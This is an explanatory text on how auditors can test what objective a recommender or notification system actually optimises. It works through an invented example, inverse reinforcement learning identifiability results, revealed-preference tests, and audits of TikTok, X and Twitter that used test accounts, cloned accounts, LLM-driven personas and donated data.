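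Small differences in wording can also change which action is best. In the invented system, a send raises today's chance of a visit by 0.2 for a fresh user and 0.1 for a tired one, and it raises the chance that the user is tired tomorrow by 0.4. Here are three things that an operator might mean by "next-day opens":

| What counts | Best action today | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The user opens the app within 24 hours of the decision | Send to everyone | A send always raises today's chance of a visit |
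| Opens within 24 hours, plus opens on the following day | Send to fresh users, hold for tired ones | A send costs 0.12 visits tomorrow, more than the 0.1 it gains from a tired user |
| Opens on the following day only | Hold for everyone | Today's visits do not count, and a send makes tiredness more likely |

From here on, "next-day opens" has the first meaning.

"Activity after 28 days" needs to be defined just as carefully. If only the 28th day counted, a single notification today would make practically no difference, because tiredness in this system wears off within days. A more useful version counts all visits over 28 days, starting with the day of the decision. By the previous section's calculation, without the discount, a send reduces later visits by about 0.114. Sending to a fresh user therefore gains 0.2 − 0.114 = 0.086 visits overall, and sending to a tired user loses 0.014.

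### Rivals, and cases that separate them

The auditor should next list the other objectives the system might be optimising. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) sets fifteen objectives beside a benchmark of independent advice, among them creating space for advertisements, learning users' preferences, and engagement and retention. The auditor should include any rival objective that would embarrass the operator if it were the true one, and state each rival in its most plausible form.

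For the invented system, the outcomes are next-day opens, visits over 28 days, and surveyed satisfaction. Suppose that each evening the operator asks a random sample of users whether they are content with how much the app contacted them that day. Among fresh users, 60 per cent are content after a send and 70 per cent after a hold. Among tired users, the figures are 30 and 60 per cent. The table gives the effect of a send on each outcome, with satisfaction measured the same day.

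| Case | Next-day opens | Visits over 28 days | Surveyed satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh user | +0.20: send | +0.086: send | −0.10: hold |
| Tired user | +0.10: send | −0.014: hold | −0.30: hold |

The actual policy sends to fresh users with probability 0.8 and to tired users with probability 0.3. If it randomises somewhat but usually takes the action that its objective favours, the frequent sends to fresh users are evidence against satisfaction as the objective, and the infrequent sends to tired users are evidence against next-day opens. Both sending rates are consistent with an objective of visits over 28 days.

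It is too early to accept the operator's claim. LinkedIn's rewards include a penalty for every notification sent, and a similar penalty here would make next-day opens a possible explanation again. With 0.15 subtracted for each send, sending to a fresh user is worth +0.05 and sending to a tired user −0.05, so a system that ignores what happens after today would also send to the fresh user and hold for the tired one.

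To tell the two apart, the auditor needs a case in which the later effect changes but the immediate effect does not. Suppose the system can occasionally use a quiet notification, such as a badge on the app icon. It raises a tired user's chance of visiting today by 0.1, as an ordinary notification does, but leaves the user tired tomorrow with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6. The later loss falls from 0.114 visits to about 0.029. A system that maximises visits over 28 days should now send to tired users, for a gain of about 0.071 visits. A system that maximises next-day opens with the charge should still not send, because neither today's gain nor the charge has changed.

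### Settling the verdict beforehand

The operator's claim might now read: "For users who had notifications switched on at the start, the system usually chooses the action that leads to more visits over the next 28 days." Before looking at any results, the auditor and the operator agree to examine one decision for each of 400 tired users who could be sent a quiet notification. They then estimate the share of decisions in which the system sends the notification. If the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share lies entirely below one half, the claim fails. If it lies entirely above, the claim passes this test. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

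With 120 sends out of 400, the share is 30 per cent and the interval runs from about 25.5 to 34.5, so the claim fails. With 188 sends, the share is 47 per cent and the interval runs from about 42 to 52, so the auditor needs more cases. If the claim survives, the auditor can rule out one rival objective, but others may favour the same actions in every case examined so far. The next section discusses this problem.

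The operator could offer two excuses after a failure, and the parties should address both before the test. The first is that the system had not yet learned how little quiet notifications tire people. That may well be true, so the parties should agree how to check it, for instance by setting a minimum number of past quiet notifications in the training data. The second is that by "long-term interest" the operator had always meant satisfaction. The system already does badly by that measure, because it sends notifications to 80 per cent of fresh users when holding them back would leave more of those users content. The operator must therefore choose a meaning before the test.

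### When the operator says that there is no single number

"No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," Beaupré says in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. He gives YouTube's objective as long-term user value, judged by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered, and points out that watch time includes time spent waiting for a payoff that never comes. Meta likewise says that no single prediction perfectly measures a post's value. Both statements are fair as descriptions of how these systems work. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) describes the ranking score as a combination of value to the user, the content provider, the platform and society.

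A combined objective still implies rates of exchange between its parts. Let w be the number of visits that the invented operator would give up for one more contented answer in the survey. Sending to a fresh user gains 0.086 visits and loses 0.10 contented answers, so sending is worthwhile only if w is below about 0.86. Later answers do not change this figure. If the system sends to fresh users and holds for tired ones, 60 per cent of each group are content, so the group a user is in tomorrow makes no difference to the survey. If the operator claims to value a contented answer at least as much as a visit, 80 per cent of its decisions about fresh users contradict that claim.

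The auditor can then look for a second case that sets a lower limit on w. Suppose the system regularly holds back birthday reminders, each of which would add 0.12 visits over 28 days but reduce contented answers by 0.08. Holding them back makes sense only if w is above 1.5. No fixed w is both below 0.86 and above 1.5, so the system is not applying one constant trade-off between visits and contented answers.

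An easier test needs no exchange rate. The auditor looks for pairs of notifications that have the same expected effect on visits, and on anything else the operator says it weighs, but where one satisfies more users. If satisfaction has any positive weight, the system should prefer that one. If it picks the other about as often over many such pairs, satisfaction has no detectable influence on the choice.

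The operator can reply that the weights vary. Meta says they do in Facebook's feed, because a like is a strong sign of value from some people, while reading time may be a better guide for those who never use the button. This is reasonable, but weights that can differ for every user and every item are compatible with any set of choices. To keep the claim testable, the operator has to state beforehand what the weights depend on, such as how often a person uses the like button. The auditor can then compare people who are alike in that respect.

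## What a system's choices can and cannot reveal about its objective

An auditor who has ruled out one rival to the operator's claimed objective may still face others that favour the same actions as the claimed one in every case so far. The auditor can work out exactly which objectives remain possible using inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which computes a policy from a reward, by starting with a policy and looking for the rewards that would make it optimal.

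The theory assumes that the auditor knows every state a user can be in, the probability of each action in each state, and how each action changes the next state. If the objective is still ambiguous even with all this information, watching a real feed for longer will not resolve the ambiguity.

### One policy, many rewards

A constant reward trivially fits anything a system does, because every policy is optimal when every action earns the same reward. For systems that choose partly at random, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes the full set of rewards that fit a given policy.

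A policy can maximise discounted reward plus a bonus for spreading its choices among the actions. The bonus is a number λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how even the probabilities are. Such a system takes better actions more often, but not always. If sending is worth 1.386 × λ more than holding, later effects included, the system sends four times as often as it holds, because 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4. As λ approaches zero, the probability that the system takes the best action approaches one.

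Their Theorem 1 starts from any policy that gives every action some chance, any discount factor γ below 1, and any choice of a number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then makes that policy the best one and makes v(s) the value of each state:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here f(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes it. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, so the sum is the average value of the next state. The value v(s) is the expected discounted total reward from state s onwards, including the entropy bonus. The total value of an action is λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and subtracting the discounted average value of the next state leaves the action's immediate reward.

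The policy does not restrict the state values, v. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The n missing numbers are the state values.

Observing one such policy therefore cannot refute the claim that the system maximises a long-run reward. Whatever the system does, some reward fits its behaviour at γ = 0.99, and another fits it at γ = 0, where only immediate reward counts.

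### Two rewards for the invented system

With λ set to 1, the invented system's sending rates of 0.8 for fresh users and 0.3 for tired ones can have a myopic or a far-sighted explanation. In the myopic explanation, γ is 0, so tomorrow drops out of the formula, and v can be zero in both states. In the far-sighted explanation, γ is 0.9, and v might be 5 for a fresh user and 0 for a tired one.

| State and action | Probability | Myopic reward | Far-sighted reward | Discounted value of tomorrow, far-sighted |
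|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, send | 0.8 | −0.223 | 2.977 | 1.8 |
| Fresh, hold | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.209 | 3.6 |
| Tired, send | 0.3 | −1.204 | −3.004 | 1.8 |
| Tired, hold | 0.7 | −0.357 | −3.957 | 3.6 |

Under the myopic reward, sending is better than holding by 1.386 for a fresh user and worse by 0.847 for a tired one. Under the far-sighted reward, sending earns more today in both states, by 3.186 and 0.953 respectively, but it cuts the discounted value of tomorrow from 3.6 to 1.8. Subtracting that loss of 1.8 gives 1.386 and −0.847 again. Both systems therefore send with probability 0.8 to a fresh user and 0.3 to a tired one, so an auditor could not distinguish them from any record of their decisions.

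The myopic system avoids sending to tired users because its reward penalises disturbing them, whatever happens afterwards. The far-sighted system would gain from disturbing them today but holds back to protect later visits. This explanation in terms of visits is an interpretation, since the formula gives amounts without reasons, but it fits a reward under which a fresh day earns at least 3.7 more than a tired day for the same action.

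From the policy, the auditor can safely report that the reward favours sends to fresh users over sends to tired ones. If d is v(fresh) − v(tired), today's advantage from sending is 1.386 + 0.4γd for a fresh user and −0.847 + 0.4γd for a tired one, so the first exceeds the second by 2.233 whatever γ and d are. The auditor cannot tell whether the reward favours sends to tired users at all. At γ = 0.9 it does if d is above about 2.35, but the sending rates contain no information about d.

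The difference between the two objectives would affect users if notifications stopped making them tired. Suppose that phones start to bundle notifications, which has this effect, and the operator retrains the system on the same reward as before. A myopic system still sends to tired users with probability 0.30. A far-sighted system had also limited its sends to tired users, but a send no longer reduces later reward, so it now sends to them with probability of about 0.72, more than twice as often as before. Its probability of sending to fresh users rises from 0.80 to 0.96.

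An auditor who uses standard software may assume that the system is myopic without noticing. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, in effect treats every state as having the same value, which amounts to making this assumption. Such a method would return the myopic reward for the invented system, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the operator had built in a concern for tired users.

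### What a second policy adds

An auditor can reduce the ambiguity by comparing two policies optimised for the same reward under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that policies under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of transitions, determine the reward up to an added constant, unless no single reward fits both policies. The constant does not matter, because adding the same reward every day changes no decision.

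A second discount factor of zero is the easiest to interpret, because the policy then reflects only today's reward. Suppose the hypothetical operator retrains the system at γ = 0, and the new policy sends to tired users 72 per cent of the time. The immediate advantage of a send is then 0.953. The overall advantage was −0.847 under the original policy, with γ = 0.9. The difference of 1.8 must come from future rewards, so d is 1.8 ÷ (0.9 × 0.4) = 5.

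The comparison can also show that no single reward fits both policies. Because the advantages for fresh and tired users always differ by 2.233, a rate of 0.72 for tired users requires a rate of 0.96 for fresh ones. If the rate for fresh users stayed at 0.80 instead, the auditor would have to look for a change in the reward or a fault in the training.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues show how to check the condition by calculating the rank of a matrix built from the two discount factors and the two sets of transition probabilities. The rank is the number of independent equations in the matrix. The auditor can recover the reward if and only if the rank is one less than twice the number of states. For the invented system, the rank must be 3, which it is if the second policy has γ = 0 or if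 sends no longer cause tiredness.

Some changes in the environment do not help identify a system's objective. Suppose rival apps become more intrusive and raise the chance that a user is tired tomorrow by 0.2, whatever the invented system does. The chance is now 0.8 after a send and 0.4 after a hold, so a send still raises it by 0.4. The rank is only 2, and both the myopic and the far-sighted system, if retrained, would send at exactly the same rates as before.

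When the conditions being compared are too similar, small measurement errors can cause large errors in the auditor's estimates. Suppose the auditor infers d, whose true value is 5, from the rates for tired users, and measures the original policy's rate as 0.32 when it is 0.30. The estimate of d changes by about 0.26 if the second policy has γ = 0, but by about 2.1 if it has γ = 0.8. Rolland and colleagues add that small errors in the transition probabilities can make the rank look sufficient when it is not, and they derive a safety margin for estimated figures.

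They also prove that some rewards cannot be determined from any number of policies. This happens when the state includes something the system cannot affect, such as the day of the week. For a notification system, this may not matter. An extra reward every Saturday would not change its decisions, because notifications don't affect when Saturday comes.

An auditor often wants to know how the system would behave in a new condition, and Rolland and colleagues show that predicting this can require less than full recovery of the reward. One of their tests used a grid world, a toy problem in which an agent moves between squares, with a wind that pushed the agent. Four policies from different wind conditions were enough to predict the best policy under any other wind, although the reward remained ambiguous. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed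 for full recovery, but two policies were still enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a far more volatile market.

### Where an auditor might find one

An operator that compares discount factors before launch, as Kuaishou did, already has the kind of policies an auditor needs if it has kept the rejected ones. The auditor would have to confirm that nothing else in the reward changed from one policy to another.

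A fixed end to the period can provide the contrast within a single policy. Cao and colleagues show that, over a finite horizon, an auditor can identify a reward that doesn't change over time from how choices change as the end approaches, provided that the actions move users among the states in sufficiently varied ways and the auditor knows the value of the final state. Suppose the invented system with the far-sighted reward ran for a fixed number of days and nothing counted afterwards. It would send to tired users with probability 0.72 on the last day, about 0.25 the day before, about 0.31 the day before that, and close to 0.30 on earlier days. The myopic system would send to them with probability 0.30 throughout. Douyin's notification system, which may sum rewards only to the end of the day, would allow a similar comparison of mornings with late evenings. But people also behave differently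 at night, and the auditor would have to separate that from the effect of the approaching deadline.

Someone with inside access can infer the reward more directly, because the formula gives the reward once v is known, and many systems that learn through the Bellman equation store estimates of v. An operator who can share these estimates can usually share the reward code too, but the inference would still be useful for checking the training. If the reward inferred from the policy and the stored values differs from the reward in the code, the training has not produced the system that its designers specified.

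An auditor could learn the most by designing the environments in which the system acts. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an experimenter who can set every transition and watch the system behave optimally each time. The experimenter first arranges states in pairs, so that one action stays put and the other switches to the partner. The system's choice reveals which state has the higher reward, and a knockout tournament finds the best and worst states. In every other state, the system then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter measures that state's reward by adjusting the odds until the choice changes. Because each experiment tests all the states at once and halves the remaining uncertainty, the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number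 of states and the precision required.

Nobody could do this to real users, because it would require deciding which of them stay tired forever. Amin and Singh therefore also consider an experimenter who has a limited set of environments and picks the one expected to rule out the most remaining candidate rewards. They tested this approach in mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error of the best standard method they tried averaged more than 5, which shows how little one environment can reveal about even a simple reward. An operator could retrain its policy in a series of simulated environments, but the auditor would then be testing the objective of the simulated system.

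### A test account changes the input

All these results apply only to a policy that has adapted to the changed conditions. However, a test account, which an auditor sets up and controls, usually changes only the existing policy's input.

Suppose an auditor opens an account with the invented operator and makes it behave like a user who never tires of notifications. The system treats the account as fresh every day and sends a notification with probability 0.8. If the auditor makes the account look tired, the probability is 0.3. Either the myopic or the far-sighted reward would produce these probabilities, so the auditor has learned the policy but nothing about the reward. The account responds to notifications differently from real users, but the policy was trained on people who do tire of them.

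Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before, but designers who knew of the change would have built a different one. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same of most systems produced by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the frozen policy generally does not.

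A change is called "pre-policy" if the system can adapt its policy to it and "post-policy" if the policy is already fixed. The test account makes a post-policy change. Removing the tiring effect of sends and then retraining is a pre-policy change, and only this change separates a sending rate of 0.30 from one of 0.72.

Kenton and colleagues also propose a test for whether a system values something for its own sake. The experimenter cuts the link between that thing and its consequences, then checks whether the policy still adapts to changes in how the thing comes about. In their example, a mouse looking for cheese on slippery ice adapts when the ice becomes more slippery. It stops adapting if its position no longer affects whether it finds the cheese, so it values its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

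For the invented system, the variable to test is a user's tiredness. The table covers a hypothetical case in which sends stop causing tiredness and the operator then retrains the system. In the last column, the operator has first made tired users visit and respond just as fresh ones do, which is possible only in a simulator.

| What the reward counts | Normal users | Users whose visits do not depend on tiredness |
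|---|---|---|
| A direct penalty for sending to tired users, with γ = 0 | No change | No change |
| Visits over a long horizon | More sends | No change |
| Visits over a long horizon, minus a penalty for every day a user is tired | More sends | More sends |

In practice, an input can carry information about the environment. A policy trained on many kinds of people may distinguish users who tire quickly from users who hardly tire at all. If a test account's history resembles the second kind, the system's response does reflect adaptation to different consequences, because the training data contained those consequences. The quiet-notification test in the previous section depends on the training data in the same way, so the auditor there had to check how many quiet notifications it contained. The auditor also has to assume that the same reward applies to both kinds of user. If the operator gives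 them different weights, as Meta says it does in Facebook's feed, a difference in treatment may come from the weights and reveal nothing about how far ahead the system looks.

Rolland and colleagues suggest another source of evidence, a single system that keeps adapting while its environment changes and its reward stays fixed. A change in how phones display notifications could serve as the environmental change if the operator retrains the system regularly and enough new data has come in. The auditor would compare sending rates before and after, and would need dated records to show that nobody had altered a reward weight in the meantime. An intermediate result, such as a rise from 0.30 to 0.45 in the rate for tired users, could mean that the system discounts the future more heavily than the far-sighted reward implies, or that it has not finished adapting.

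### Whether any objective fits at all

The system may also have no effective objective. Economists developed a test for this for shoppers, and Krishnamurthy (2025) applies it to machines in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. The observer varies prices, records what the shopper buys within a budget, and checks whether any utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible purchase, could explain all the choices. The only requirement is that the function treat more of any good as better.

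Another hypothetical system has 12 points per user each day to divide between news alerts and alerts about friends. Each morning, the operator gives it the number of points needed for each kind of alert.

| Day | Cost of a news alert | Cost of a friend alert | What the system sends | Cost of that choice | Cost of the other day's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 news, 5 friend | 12 | 9 |
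| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 news, 2 friend | 12 | 9 |

On day 1, the system could have sent the mix it chose on day 2 and spent the remaining 3 points on more news alerts. It sent the first mix instead, so its utility function, if it has one, must rank the first mix above the second. By the same reasoning, its choice on day 2 implies the opposite ranking, so no utility function is consistent with both choices.

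Afriat's theorem extends this reasoning to any number of observations. A fitting utility function exists exactly when no chain of choices leads back to its start in a contradiction of this kind. One can check this by looking for a utility u for each day's choice and a positive number m for the worth of an extra point that day. For every pair of days j and k, these must satisfy

u(k) ≤ u(j) + m(j) × (cost of day k's choice at day j's prices − cost of day j's choice)

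In the example, the bracket is 9 − 12 = −3 in both directions, so u(2) ≤ u(1) − 3m(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − 3m(2) must both hold. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3 × (m(1) + m(2)), which is impossible when m(1) and m(2) are both positive.

The previous section's test, which compared birthday reminders with ordinary notifications, was stricter than Afriat's test. It ruled out a constant rate of exchange between visits and contented answers. A system that gives less weight to each additional visit could fail that test and still have a consistent utility function, so its operator would have some room to respond to the failure, but much less if the system failed Afriat's test.

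Passing the consistency test reveals little about which objective the system has. If the system had sent 8 news alerts and 2 friend alerts on day 1, and the reverse on day 2, each choice would have exceeded the other day's limit, so the data would contain no contradiction and many objective functions would fit. Krishnamurthy notes that any increasing transformation of a fitting function also fits. An auditor can use the theorem to construct a fitting function from the data, but cannot tell from this whether it is the system's true objective.

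A system that fails the test may still have an objective. One that prefers fewer alerts, for example, could fail because the test assumes that more is better. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) use the theorem to probe an enemy radar with a drone's movements. They point out that measurement errors can also produce violations, and they build a statistical test to allow for this. They leave aside a radar that detects the probing and responds misleadingly. A system that chooses partly at random raises a similar difficulty to measurement error, since its choices on two days may conflict by chance.

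Afriat's test can work without retraining, unlike recovering a reward from two policies. But the system must receive the costs as an input and recompute its best allocation each time. If the policy does not receive the costs, its choices cannot respond to them, and a contradiction would not be evidence about its objective.

### When the auditor assumes the wrong horizon

An auditor who infers a reward must also assume a discount factor, transition probabilities and a model of how the system turns rewards into choices. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that none of the standard models of choice is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong transition probabilities.

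The invented system shows how such an error could mislead an audit. Suppose the auditor obtains the stored values, 5 for fresh users and 0 for tired ones, but believes that γ is 0.4 when it is 0.9. The auditor would calculate the advantage of sending to a tired user today as −0.847 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 5 = −0.047, but the true figure is 0.953. The auditor would therefore report that the system gains nothing today from disturbing tired users, when it actually gains a good deal and forgoes that gain for later reward.

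*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that even a slightly wrong discount factor removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. The inferred reward may still be nearly right in a particular case, but the auditor can't rely on that. An error in λ matters much less. Halving λ and the values together halves every reward in the invented system, which changes the units but not the order of the policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a wrong λ is the only error the entropy-based model used here can tolerate if the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly.

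A second policy doesn't necessarily expose a wrong discount factor. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, show that an auditor who assumes the wrong discount factors will find either no reward that fits or a unique one that may be false. The second outcome can occur in the invented system if the auditor has the original policy and the one retrained at γ = 0, but believes that the original had γ = 0.5. Then d comes out as 1.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 9 instead of 5. The inferred reward reproduces both policies perfectly, but it makes a fresh day without a notification worth 7.7 more than a tired one, when the true figure is 3.7. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, using more than two policies usually left only a small set of discount factors for which any reward fitted, so a third policy is worth asking for.

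The operator's own claims could lead the auditor to assume the wrong planning horizon. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who can collect a nearby reward or a more distant one and looks only a few steps ahead. The person takes the nearby reward because the other is out of view. An observer who assumes long-range planning concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. An auditor who accepts the operator's claim that a system is "long-term" could make the same mistake, and read the system's neglect of later visits as evidence that its objective gives them little value.

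Assuming that the system always takes the best action also causes problems. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that a model with this assumption is not robust to any misspecification, while models that allow for random choice tolerate more. The invented system sometimes sends and sometimes holds in both states, so applying the optimal model strictly would lead to the absurd conclusion that the two actions are equally good for everyone.

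Allowing for randomness in a system's choices helps only if the randomness reflects the worth of the actions. To collect data, the invented operator might override a fixed rule, "send to fresh users, hold for tired ones", with a coin toss in 40 per cent of decisions about fresh users and 60 per cent of those about tired ones. The sending rates would again be 0.8 and 0.3, but the figure of 2.233 would result from the coin tosses rather than the reward. Training can also fail to produce an optimal policy. Most of the policies in LinkedIn's simulations did no better than the one behind their training data, and an auditor who treated one of those as optimal would infer a reward that nobody had chosen.

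An auditor who can't establish the discount factor can repeat the inference over a range of values and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them. With the stored values of 5 and 0, the invented system gains today from sending to fresh users at every discount factor. Whether it gains today from sending to tired users depends on whether γ is above or below about 0.42, so the auditor should leave that question open until the operator produces the training settings.

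## Probing from outside with test accounts and volunteers

An auditor without access to the training settings can open test accounts, or recruit people who already have accounts, and record what the system recommends to them. Such probes change only the system's input, so several objectives may fit the results. The results can still rule out some objectives, provided the auditor works out beforehand what a system with each objective would recommend to those accounts.

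### Scripted accounts in pairs

The simplest test account follows a script, such as "watch every cooking video to the end and skip the rest". The auditor runs a second account that differs in one way but follows the same script, then compares the recommendations the two receive.

In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a user's apparent age. They ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days, each pairing a minor with an adult of the same interests, gender and location. Software labelled 7,095 videos, found advertising of some kind in 1,346 and compared its topics with the accounts' interests. The advertisements that TikTok sells showed no sign of matching the minors' interests, as EU law requires. Promotional videos for which TikTok receives no payment did match them, five to eight times as strongly as the sold advertisements matched the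 adults' interests. TikTok had apparently stopped personalising the advertisements it sells for minors, while its recommender continued to personalise the other promotional videos. Three pairs is a small sample however many videos the accounts watch, because one unusual account among the three minors would affect a third of the evidence.

### Cloned accounts and TikTok's controls

Two accounts running the same script soon get different feeds, because feeds are partly random and each account reacts to the videos it is shown. Cloning gives a new account the same record of watched and skipped videos as an existing one, so the two differ only in what the auditor makes them do next. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used cloning to test whether people can get TikTok to stop showing them a subject.

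They first checked that cloning worked. One account watched the cooking videos in its feed, and four clones received its history. The researchers then fetched the next 200 videos for each account without sending any reaction, since even skipping would have altered the feed. They could not tell the clones from the original by the number of cooking videos, and all five accounts received far more of these videos than three new accounts did.

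The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each subject and three phases of 200 videos:

1. An account searched for the subject, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on the subject that appeared in its feed while skipping all others.
2. Two clones of that account skipped everything. Two more watched each video on the subject and then marked it "Not Interested".
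3. One clone from each pair went back to watching the subject, while its twin continued as before.

The feed adapted quickly in the first phase. Out of 200 videos each, the cooking account got 89 about cooking, the betting account got 89 about betting and the fitness account got 76 about fitness. Accounts that skipped every video got 17 about cooking, 3 about betting and 3 about fitness.

In a preliminary test, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the videos shown to clones that kept watching it, 16 per cent for clones that skipped it and 4.75 per cent for clones that used the button. In the main experiment, the button reduced the subject significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs. Clones that had skipped the subject and then resumed watching it got significantly more of it than their twins in 11 of 15 runs. For clones that had used the button, this happened in 5 of 15 runs.

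The button's effect is some evidence that TikTok does not rank by expected viewing time alone. The clones had just watched the video when they pressed the button, so a system that ranked that way should have kept showing them videos on the same subject. The effect does not show whether TikTok optimises for satisfaction or retention, because TikTok may have found that people leave if the feed ignores the button. A filter outside the ranking could also explain the effect.

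The relapses are harder to interpret, because a person who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind, and a system that served them well would respond. Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would see effects of the same size, since the test accounts had a single interest, never liked or followed anything, and were unusually persistent in refusing.

### Accounts run by a language model

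In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o respond to posts on X as 14 personas, because a simple script cannot decide whether a 60-year-old conservative, for example, would like a particular post. They wrote the personas from US census data and a survey-based classification of political views. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

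The team planned 1,120 accounts, 80 for each persona, but some failed X's verification at sign-up and 826 ran. They collected data from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each. Half the sessions were on the For You feed and half on the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

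Their first comparison keeps the account fixed and varies the feed. The changes in the table are relative, so toxic posts rose from 3.9 per cent of the Following feed to about 5.4 per cent of the For You feed.

| Type of post | Share of the Following feed | Change in the For You feed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
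| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |

Toxic posts rose by 80.3 per cent for left-leaning personas but did not change significantly for right-leaning ones, a large difference that the averages obscure. Right-leaning posts rose by similar amounts for both groups. Morosini and colleagues regard this as consistent with the recommender promoting such posts in general, and not with it matching posts to users' politics.

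These figures describe what the feed delivers, and many objectives could produce them. The For You feed also draws on strangers' posts, so the comparison mixes the effect of a wider pool of posts with the effect of the ranking. The accounts' behaviour may also have contributed. They opened the replies to 57 per cent of posts, and a system that rewards conversation could have responded by showing them posts that start arguments.

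The second comparison keeps behaviour fixed and varies the personal details available to X. Within each persona, some accounts had a different declared age, a name suggesting a different gender, or a different location. Averaged over all personas, two of 18 estimated effects were significant at the 5 per cent level, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Of 252 estimates for single personas, 26 were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Joint tests also indicated that the effects differed between personas. An auditor who studies only the average may miss a signal's effect if it can reverse from one kind of user to another.

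### Donated data and browser tools

Volunteers can supply years of real behaviour, which test accounts lack. In a data donation, people share records of their own use of a platform. The auditor does not vary anything and can control for other factors only by comparing similar people. The records can also be incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) point out in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* that posts may have disappeared before a researcher collects them.

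Without an experiment, it can also be unclear what causes what. Using tweets from January and February 2023, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) estimated in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* that Twitter's ranking cut the exposure of tweets with no likes by about 88 per cent. But they measured likes weeks after the tweets were posted, and a tweet that few people saw had little chance of getting any, so low exposure may partly explain the lack of likes.

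A browser tool lets the auditor compare two feeds for the same person at the same moment. Milli, Carroll and colleagues used one in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), which is probably the closest outside test of an objective. Their data come from 11 to 27 February 2023, before Twitter became X and well before the current ranking code.

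The 806 participants lived in the United States and used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for them and covered the page so they could not read it yet. The researchers also retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like that author's. The study could therefore compare the two rankings for the same person at the same time.

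Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) reported the sizes of the effects in a preprint under the same title, using standard deviations based on how much tweets in the chronological feed vary. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17).

A feed ranked by what users say they want should do better on the survey than an unranked feed. Participants did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter had selected. The team also built a feed from the tweets each person rated highest, which contained less anger and hostility but possibly more posts that agreed with the reader's own views. For political tweets, the results are evidence that the 2023 system was not effectively optimising for stated preferences.

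These results are weak evidence either way about retention, because the study took one snapshot and did not track who came back. One failed prediction shows how hard it is to infer the objective from outside. Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they assumed that platforms select for retention and that good feelings bring people back. Readers reported more of all four emotions. Either retention influenced the ranking less than the team assumed, or good feelings are not what brings people back.

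*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether X's feed fits users' values. The researchers collected feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024, used a language model to label each post for 19 values, such as tradition and caring, and compared these labels with each user's own ranking of the values. Posts from followed accounts fitted that ranking moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the ranking. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

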